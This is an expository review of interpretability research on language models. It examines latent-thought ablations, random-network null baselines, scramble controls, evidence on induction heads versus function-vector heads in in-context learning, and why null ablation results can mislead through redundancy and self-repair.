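Some recent language models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. Such a model feeds its final hidden state back in as its next input instead of turning it into a word, and repeats this several times before answering. Researchers call these states latent thoughts and often describe them as a scratchpad. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested that description by removing or replacing the thoughts.

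*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) examined two designs, Coconut and CODI, in versions of GPT-2 small, using arithmetic and a task that required following links through a graph. Earlier work had found that Coconut's "thoughts", the states it feeds back as input, seem to represent several branches of the graph and then concentrate on the right one, like a search. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model on the same curriculum, but with fixed learned tokens in place of the thoughts. The control showed the same pattern, so the pattern is not evidence that feeding states back produces a search.

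They then removed the thoughts altogether. The last row in the table is a version of Coconut trained with its curriculum partly out of order.

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, lessons mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

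Coconut's search pattern appeared on the graph task, where the model performs just as well without its continuous thoughts. In arithmetic, removing them greatly reduced Coconut's performance but improved that of the version trained with mixed lessons.

A model that normally uses its thoughts might still solve the problem another way without them. Aswal and colleagues therefore also took the activations at the thought positions from one problem, inserted them while the model ran on a problem with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards the first problem's answer. This had no effect on the graph task. In arithmetic, replacing all the thoughts at once moved the output strongly towards the first problem's answer in both Coconut and CODI, so the thoughts in that task carry information about the particular problem.

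In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) replaced the four thoughts that a 14-billion-parameter chess model produces before each move. Kshirsagar tested the model on 100 positions, before and after a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves.

| What fills the four positions | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
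| One fixed vector, the average of many thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors as long as that average | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the thoughts with a fixed vector did no harm, even though the vector contains no information about the board. The collapse with zeros therefore came from an input unlike any in the model's training. If Kshirsagar had tested only zeros, the collapse would have looked like evidence that the model needs its thoughts. A repeat of the test on the later model, with 1,000 positions, confirmed that the fixed and random vectors made no detectable difference, while removing the thoughts made performance slightly worse.

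Kshirsagar concludes that the benefit of training with latent thoughts ended up in the model's weights and that the model doesn't use the thoughts as it plays. This is convincing for legal moves. But the model found the best move only 9–10% of the time, about as often as random choice among legal moves would, so these experiments provide little evidence about tasks where a model reasons well. Aswal and colleagues' arithmetic results are another reason not to generalise. None of Kshirsagar's six conditions used real thoughts from another board, which would have removed the relevant information while keeping each thought realistic.

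### The dead-salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested a very large number of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance. *Go Figure* (2025) notes that people often cite the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable, although it was meant only to show that researchers should make this correction.

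Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem in a form that is harder to correct. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The usual correction would eliminate these correlations, but it would not rule out an effect that is far above chance yet no larger than in a random network.

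They want researchers to state an explicit null hypothesis, a specific account of how the result could arise without the claimed mechanism, and test against it. The simplest null is a network with the same architecture and random weights. Researchers run their whole analysis on many such networks and calculate a Monte Carlo p-value in the same way as for matched ablations, with random networks in place of random sets of heads. Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value just under 0.05.

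Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing results, with 100 randomised networks each.

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer did they differ significantly from probes on random networks.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than random networks.
- **Geography in a small Pythia model.** A probe can predict the latitude and longitude of a place from the model's activations. The word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45 (1 would be perfect). Passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than random ones, and by the end the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

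The geography result still holds when the model is compared with random layers instead of guessing, but less of it can be attributed to the trained layers. All of the model's geographical information seems to come from its layers when the baseline is guessing, but the comparison with random layers shows that much of it was already in the word vectors and that the trained layers improved it only slightly.

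This argument also applies to interventions. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which circuit discovery and causal abstraction also produced plausible explanations of random networks. They also call the random-network test a low bar, because a result can pass it and still fit several incompatible explanations. In the OR circuit, for instance, an explanation containing only A is exactly as faithful as one containing only B. Randomising the weights does not reveal this problem, but setting A and B separately does, because both explanations then make wrong predictions and only one that contains both components is right.

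### What untrained networks contain

An untrained network's random layers mix the incoming word vectors without erasing them, so the activations still identify most words. A probe that reads parts of speech from such a network is detecting information that is there. Méloux and colleagues accept this, and say that their result does not mean that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one shows how much training added. Heap and colleagues similarly allow that an autoencoder may faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs.

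Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, make the same objection to the tests of Adebayo and colleagues. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A map for a random network may well highlight it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then be alike even if the method were perfect.

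Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks that depend on different parts of the same image. They added shapes to some of the digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and neither map resembled the one for a random network. Guided Backprop also worked on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, when only one photograph determined the label.

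So Guided Backprop can reflect what a network has learned. But on ordinary photographs, its maps still look the same for trained and random networks, so maps of such photographs are little help in finding out what a classifier has learned.

Other diagnostics differ clearly between trained and untrained networks. In the model that Şahin and colleagues studied, for example, the top prefix-matching scores were far higher after training than at the random starting weights, so the architecture alone cannot explain the trained model's scores.

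Whether a trained network scores higher than an untrained one can also depend on the scoring method. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) compared both kinds of network with activity in V1, the first visual area of the human brain. When regression was used to predict the activity, the untrained network's correlation was 0.021 to 0.045 lower than the trained one's. The untrained network scored higher under another common method, which compares the patterns of similarity between images.

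### Choosing a scramble

A good scramble removes the property the claim is about and keeps everything else that could produce the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a careful example. The researchers patched hidden states from a model's written reasoning into runs where it answers directly, and trained probes to predict which states would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position.

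The researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position. If 80% of states at one position succeed and 40% at another, those rates stay the same, and only the link between a state's content and its success disappears. Shuffling all the labels would also have removed the effect of position, making the control too easy to beat. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on those shuffled within positions. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the average advantage was 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

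Shuffling can also be too easy a test when the quantities being tested vary smoothly. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations, where quantities such as temperature change gradually from point to point. Shuffling the points destroys that smoothness, so every smooth quantity passes the test, whether or not the network learned it. *PhysSAE* instead uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as controls. The networks trained on other equations are the stricter control because they have everything that training normally produces except knowledge of the equation in question.

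The claim also determines which part of a network to randomise. Replacing the weights of one layer tests whether a structure depends on that layer, and an earlier checkpoint shows what later training added. Méloux and colleagues also suggest rotating the activations at random. A rotation $R$ preserves every length and angle, so for any probe direction $w$,

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w\cdot h.$$

A new linear probe can therefore do exactly as well after the rotation as before it, so the control can't test claims about what a layer contains. But the rotation spreads each neuron's value over many others, which makes it a good control for the claim that *single neurons* represent something.

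Sometimes no scramble removes only the property being tested. Ravishankar and colleagues removed the last traces of word order only by replacing all the tokens with random ones, which also destroyed the information about which words occur together. In such cases researchers can measure how much of the property remains, as Ravishankar and colleagues did when they tried to recover word order from the shuffled models. They can also use more than one scramble. If a result disappears both when they shuffle the words and when they remove the model's position information, the loss of order is a better explanation than a side effect of either change.

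## Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

Researchers have applied nearly every kind of test to the claim that induction heads produce in-context learning, and they still disagree, partly because they use "in-context learning" for two abilities. One is few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task and the model must answer a new case. The other is predicting tokens better later in a text than earlier. Olsson and colleagues measured this second ability by the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text, now usually called the token-loss difference. They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and they accept that it doesn't isolate particular behaviours.

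"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. This hypothesis covers more than literal copying because it includes "fuzzy" induction heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones.

### Moving the transition

Over 75% of the final token-loss difference appears in the same early window as the jump in prefix-matching scores. Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the jump. The models got much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which recurs in the passage, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". Copying would produce that mistake, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", whereas a general improvement in prediction would not.

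They then changed the architecture so that induction heads no longer need a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In this "smeared key" version, each head's key at position $j$ is a mixture of two keys,

$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that the head learns and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is near 0, the key at each position describes the token before it. A head can then find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one without help from another layer.

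If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, smeared keys should make it appear in one-layer models and might make it appear sooner in deeper ones. Both happened. The one-layer result counts against the rival explanation that the jump happens when a network learns to pass information between layers, since a one-layer model has no second layer. But smeared keys would help any mechanism that uses the previous token. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the *minimal* mechanism for a large improvement in in-context learning, and that larger models may have others.

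### What the first ablations covered

Olsson and colleagues also ablated single heads more than 50,000 times across the checkpoints of their smaller models. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference seemed to come from induction heads, from the start of the jump to the end of training.

Ablating most *other* heads raised the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of language or the context, so if an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context can improve predictions more. A higher difference therefore does not always mean a better model.

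Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because in-context learning could come from attention and MLP layers working together. Two heads that do the same job can also hide each other's importance. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their largest models, partly because of the cost, which grows faster than model size. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
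|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The mechanistic evidence for large models includes a few individual heads. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model had a prefix-matching score of 0.94. The researchers gave the model lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention from each colon went to the right earlier positions. The head can therefore match categories as well as exact tokens, but nobody removed it to test whether the model needed it for the task.

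Olsson and colleagues also warn that their argument is stronger for the time of the jump than for the end of training. The token-loss difference stays roughly constant after the jump, but the mechanisms that produce it could change.

### Few-shot tasks with the answer in the prompt

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran ablations on larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy. In most of their artificial tasks, the model had to label a sequence "Foo" if it followed a pattern and "Bar" if it did not. The repetition task, for example, used sequences like "X H X H". In the word-pair task, the label was "Foo" for particular pairs of categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. No example in the prompt shared a word with the new case, so "mango monkey" could not be an example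 if the new case was "mango shark".

They took the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about 31 of the 1,024 in Llama-3-8B, and replaced each head's output with its average output on other text. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. In a third condition, attention knockout, they kept the chosen heads but stopped each token from attending, in those heads, to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. The table gives Llama's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt; guessing scores 50%.

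| Task | Unchanged | Induction heads ablated | Only their induction pattern blocked | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

Ablating the induction heads hurt performance far more than the matched control did. The knockout is even more informative because it removes only the attention behaviour that defines these heads. On the letter tasks, it hurt performance nearly as much as ablation. On word pairs, it lowered performance by 17 points, compared with 30 for ablation, so these heads probably also help with that task in some other way. Blocking attention to the same number of other positions in the same heads would be a more precise control than removing random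 heads.

Ablating the same heads also reduced few-shot performance on ordinary language tasks to close to the level reached with no examples. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that induction heads are essential to few-shot learning. In the artificial tasks, though, the correct label nearly always appears in the prompt, so a model can answer by copying it, which many few-shot tasks do not allow.

### Function-vector heads

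A model given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt. In 2023 and 2024, groups led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel found that models form a compact representation of such a task, which Todd's group called a function vector. Researchers can extract this vector from the outputs of certain attention heads and add it to the model's activations on another prompt. The model then often performs the task, even if the new prompt contains no useful examples.

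Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that supply these vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head $a$ in three steps.

1. Average the head's output over many prompts for a task $t$, giving $\bar a^t$.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples in a prompt, so that Greece might go with Beijing. Call the result $\tilde p$.
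3. Run the model on $\tilde p$ with the head's output replaced by $\bar a^t$, and record how much the model's output for the right answer $y$ rises:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

If the probability of "Cairo" is 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. The final score is an average over many prompts and tasks.

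In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function-vector score. In the others, 5–15% of the top induction heads were also top function-vector heads. Yet the two scores are related, since in most models the top function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating a large group of heads with high induction scores will therefore remove some function-vector heads too.

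Yin and Steinhardt first ablated heads without correcting for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. They then repeated the ablation, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered it a lot. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

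The correction mainly affects large ablations. Where the two top-2% lists do not overlap, sparing the heads on one list makes no difference until an ablation removes more than 2% of all heads, and Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20%.

The comparison between the two types of head somewhat favours function-vector heads. The function-vector score measures the effect of an intervention on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures attention to random tokens, so heads selected by the first score should matter more on few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt selected and tested heads on different tasks, which prevents chance success on particular tasks from inflating the results, but this bias remains. The comparison between induction heads and *random* heads does not have this bias, and it is stronger evidence against the original hypothesis.

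Function-vector heads may also be a mixed group. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides them into "writers" and "cancellers", which have opposing effects, so ablating all of them together measures only their net effect.

### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the token-loss difference, and on that measure the result reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed the difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. In their smallest models, neither ablation had a clearly different effect from ablating random heads. This fits poorly with the strong effects Olsson and colleagues found in small models, although the two groups used different architectures.

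*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same reversal in newer models and helps to explain it. Beyond the first few tokens of a text, ablating function-vector heads raises the loss by an amount that soon levels off. The harm from ablating induction heads keeps growing with position, since a longer text contains more to copy. With invented numbers, the effect on the token-loss difference looks like this:

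| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Function-vector heads ablated | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads ablated | 3.05 | 2.85 | 0.20 |

The function-vector ablation raises the loss more at both positions here, but subtracting one loss from the other cancels the increase. The token-loss difference therefore mostly measures whatever lowers the loss more on late tokens than on early ones, and in ordinary text much of that is copying.

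The same paper also compared an ordinary model with two trained differently, one by adding layers during training and one by running the same layers repeatedly. Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in all three. But ablating many induction heads while sparing function-vector heads did more harm in the two unusual models than in the ordinary one, which limits how far the few-shot result extends.

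It is less clear why Crosbie and Shutova reached the opposite conclusion from Yin and Steinhardt when both measured few-shot accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova did not spare function-vector heads, so some of the damage may come from disrupting those heads. Their artificial tasks also let the model copy its answer. Repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" experiments while sparing function-vector heads would separate these explanations. If the damage remained, the type of task would be the better explanation.

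### Heads that change type during training

Yin and Steinhardt looked at eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models to find out how the two types of head develop. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction.

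They offer two explanations. The first is that induction helps a head learn a more effective mechanism, which then replaces it. The second is that these heads perform several functions at once, and their induction scores fall as their attention is divided among more functions. They prefer the first, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms performance a lot. But the first explanation does not account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

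Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, roughly 15,000 training steps before function-vector heads appeared. Function-vector heads therefore cannot have started the improvement. Induction heads could have, but so could anything else that developed early.

### Training without a reward for copying

The model that Şahin and colleagues trained with copyable tokens left out of the loss also tests the developmental claim. They masked a token if the pair formed by it and the token before it had already occurred in the text. This removed nearly a third of the tokens, so worse copying might have come simply from less training. They checked this with a third model, for which they masked equally many tokens at random. At step 5,000, the models' accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens was:

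| Training | Repetition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% |
| Random tokens masked | 93.5% |
| Copyable tokens masked | 13.3% |

The result therefore depended on which tokens were masked rather than how many. Twelve of the normal model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with only one in the model with copyable tokens masked.

Şahin and colleagues then tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as translating a word or naming a capital. Answers recur in some of these tasks, so a model can still succeed by repeating one from the examples. The researchers therefore tested each task twice, once with ordinary examples and once with examples that never contained the right answer. The table gives average accuracy at the end of training, with five examples in each prompt.

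| Tasks | Ordinary examples: normal model | Ordinary examples: masked model | Answer excluded: normal model | Answer excluded: masked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
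| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

With ordinary examples, the masked model did significantly better on 13 tasks and worse on nine. With the answer excluded, it did better on 26 and worse on two. The models also acquired the ability at about the same time. In two further pairs of runs with the answer excluded, both models stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved together. The token-loss difference did not reflect this improvement. In the masked models of those runs, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative.

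Neither version of the test is neutral, however. The masked loss counts only predictions where the correct next token has never followed the current token earlier in the text. This removes the reward for copying, but it also lets the model lower its loss by ruling out every earlier continuation. Prefix matching is useful for finding those continuations, which may be why the model's strongest prefix-matching heads mostly worked against copying.

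In a few-shot prompt, the same punctuation usually comes before every answer, so a model that has learned to avoid earlier continuations will avoid the answers in the examples. This lowers its accuracy when one of those answers is right and raises it when all of them are wrong. Copying has the opposite effect. When the researchers excluded the right answer from the examples in a sentiment task, the masked model's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 36.8% and the normal model's fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. The fairest comparisons are translation and word forms, where excluding the answer hardly changed either model's score. The masked model was somewhat better at both, though avoiding the wrong answers may have helped it there too.

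So these abilities can develop without a strong reward for exact copying and without the sudden rise in prefix matching. Function-vector heads also formed in the masked model, and ablating them did more harm than ablating heads with high prefix-matching scores. The trained normal model depended more heavily on part of the induction circuit. Ablating its two strongest previous-token heads brought accuracy close to zero, while similar ablations did less harm in the masked model.

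### Fuzzy copying, seeds and scale

Masking exact repeats does not test the fuzzy version of the hypothesis, because the model still gains from copying the continuation of a *similar* token. Şahin and colleagues also trained a model with a stricter mask, which covered near matches such as "National" with and without a leading space and removed 52.5% of the tokens. Average few-shot accuracy fell to 10.9% with ordinary examples and 12.8% with the answer excluded, both below the normal model's accuracy. In the second setting, however, the model trained with the stricter mask still did better than the normal one on 16 of the 26 tasks with significant differences.

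Şahin and colleagues think that the stricter mask also removed useful training unrelated to copying. They may be right, since the similarity threshold was deliberately broad. But the fuzzy hypothesis also predicts the lower accuracy. Masking 52.5% of tokens at random would help distinguish the two explanations, but their random control matched only the milder mask and ran for only 5,000 steps.

The main comparison uses one seed and models with 1 billion parameters. Runs with two other seeds showed similar patterns but used different hardware and numerical precision. A single pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters also showed a similar pattern. In that pair, the masked model scored 25.2% and the other model 23.0% with ordinary examples, and they scored 30.3% and 18.4% with the answer excluded. Every model had low accuracy on many tasks. Larger models might also develop abilities that depend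 on copying in ways these tasks do not test.

In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues applied a penalty later in training to test whether copying merely hides a better ability. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, and the model must combine two endings in a way that no example shows. Copying the closest example gives a different, wrong answer. They continued training a 360-million-parameter model while penalising ten heads for attending to the ending in the closest example. Those heads' attention to it fell almost to zero, but the model still never produced the right form, so penalising copying at this stage was not enough to create the ability to combine endings.

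### Extra practice at copying

If more induction heads mean better few-shot learning, extra training on copying should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short artificial snippets into ordinary training text. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. The chance of inserting one before a piece of ordinary text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero. They trained other models on snippets that repeated the tokens in reverse order, or on a mixture of both kinds. They used the same amount of computation for all models of a given size and averaged results over three seeds.

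On 14 standard few-shot benchmarks, the snippets made almost no difference. At 1 billion parameters, the best model trained with snippets averaged 24.3, and the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2. On 19 simpler tasks, such as picking the next item in a series, the two kinds of training did about equally well at smaller sizes, but training only on natural text was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

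Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening a mechanism's signature does not necessarily make the model depend on it. Their largest models do not really test this, because at that size the snippets did not strengthen the signature. The natural-text model had earlier and higher peaks in its induction scores than the model trained on forward copying, and 12 of its selected heads had positive scores, compared with six. It also did better on the simpler tasks, so at this size higher induction scores accompanied better performance. The evidence against a link comes from the models with 130 and 500 million parameters, where induction appeared in earlier layers but few-shot accuracy did not improve.

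Adding snippets also displaced ordinary text, and the models trained with them predicted held-out text worse at every size. At 1 billion parameters, their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 14.9, compared with 14.1 without snippets. Better induction heads could have helped in-context learning while having less ordinary text hurt it.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in average accuracy on the simpler tasks, with the change for random heads in brackets.

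| Training | 130 million parameters | 500 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| Forward copying | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| Backward copying | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| Mixed | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

Removing induction heads hurt the natural-text model most at every size. Sabry and Belz suggest that early practice at copying creates spare induction heads, so no small group is essential. The random ablations complicate this, because once their effect is subtracted, the natural-text model depends most on induction heads only at the smallest and largest sizes. At 500 million parameters, removing induction heads did 10.4 points more harm than removing random heads in the natural-text model, but 14.1 points more in the model trained on forward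 copying. Some random ablations improved accuracy, by up to 17%, which also suggests that these measurements are noisy.

### Copying, few-shot tasks and development

The claim that induction heads contribute to copying has the best support. Ablation, attention knockout and clamping during training all support it, and the mechanism explains how a head could copy. It is less clear how much a model depends on any one head. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the head with the highest induction score impaired copying significantly more than removing random heads in some small models, but the effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more. Across eight models, the top induction score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the gain from context, which was not significant. The top scores varied little, from 0.869 to 0.978, which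 would make a correlation hard to detect.

The claim that induction heads cause few-shot learning is best supported in small models and when the prompt contains the answer. When the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, function-vector heads matter more, and in most of the larger models tested, induction heads added little beyond them. The claim that induction heads are the mechanism of in-context learning is therefore too broad, although it was a reasonable interpretation of the token-loss difference.

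Şahin and colleagues provide good evidence against the strongest form of the developmental claim, that a model must go through the sudden rise in induction heads before it can learn few-shot tasks. A weaker form could still be true. Their masked model retained some prefix matching, and its training still rewarded matching similar tokens. Either might have been enough to help function-vector heads develop.

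### An experiment on the developmental link

Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form. Şahin and colleagues tried several similar interventions, but most of these attempts failed. When they penalised prefix matching on random sequences, the model stopped prefix matching on those sequences but still copied in natural text. When they penalised it on the training text, the prefix-matching scores fell, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. When they reset any head whose score exceeded 0.3 to random weights, a small model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. Resetting the optimiser's record of those heads as well caused training to stall.

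A better test would keep the text and the loss unchanged and apply Crosbie and Shutova's attention knockout to every head from the first step of training. The knockout would also have to cover the neighbouring positions. Researchers would need to confirm directly that the model could not continue repeated random tokens, since a low prefix-matching score would not be enough to show this. A control model would have the same number of other positions blocked, at similar distances.

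The block should end at different times in different runs. Function-vector heads normally appear at around step 16,000 in Pythia models, so some runs should keep the block until well after that. If models must learn induction first, function-vector heads should appear and accuracy on non-copying tasks should rise only after the block ends, and later in runs where it ends later. Otherwise, both should happen at the usual time, while the block is still in place. A second set of runs that also blocked attention to tokens that follow *similar* tokens would test the fuzzy version.

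If every answer in the few-shot tests follows a colon, the block stops the final colon from attending to any earlier answer, so even a model with working function-vector heads might fail. Using a different separator for each example would avoid this. Each setting would also need several seeds, because abilities appear at different times in different runs.

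## What it shows when removing a component changes nothing

In Singh and colleagues' two-layer network, ablating any one of the eight induction heads in the second layer hardly affected accuracy. This does not show that all eight heads are idle, because a network with no second-layer heads could not have an induction circuit. Researchers disagree about how to read such null results. Some treat them as evidence that the network does not use the component. Others reply that another component may do the same job, or may start doing it once the first is gone.

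### Two components that are each enough

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how a network can build an OR gate from a single ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

Suppose that components A and B both output 1 on some prompt.

| Removed | $a$ | $b$ | $1-a-b$ | Output $y$ |
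|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ablating either component alone changes nothing, but ablating both destroys the behaviour. A component that feeds into nothing would also score zero when ablated alone, so single ablations can't distinguish it from these two. Gradients can't either, because the ReLU is flat at −1 and a small change in the input $a$ doesn't change the output $y$. Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic search methods, and none of them found both inputs.

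Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the idea of causation behind ablation, which philosophers associate with David Hume and David Lewis. On this view, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this test neither rock caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's rock would have broken it if hers had not.

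One objection is that effects in neural networks come in degrees, so removing any redundant component should have at least a small effect. Mueller answers that the effect can be very small when two neurons both push a third towards its maximum activation, and that researchers usually discard components whose effects fall below some threshold. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where similar contributions tend to add up.

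In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small for important connections twice, once by noising and once by denoising. Noising tends to miss the inputs of an OR gate, because either input is enough to activate it, so they classed connections that only denoising found as OR inputs. Removing one of these had little effect. In the task about Mary and John, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function. The classification is approximate because it depends on the two searches returning about the same number of connections.

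Denoising is less use against preemption. It inserts a component's activation from the clean run, and a preempted component was inactive in that run.

### Self-repair

Preemption is better documented in language models, where researchers usually call it self-repair. Later components change their outputs in ways that compensate for an ablation. Wang and colleagues found the first example, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much these heads can mask the effect of an ablation. On their prompts, the model favoured the correct name by 2.57 logits. Removing all three name movers lowered this only to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together had 1.9 times the effect of removing each separately and adding the results.

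Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was responsible for self-repair. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would reward having backup components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled it out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's direct and total effects on the answer's logit. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit if nothing else changes. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers recompute.

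For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes information that later layers use. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the most likely token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

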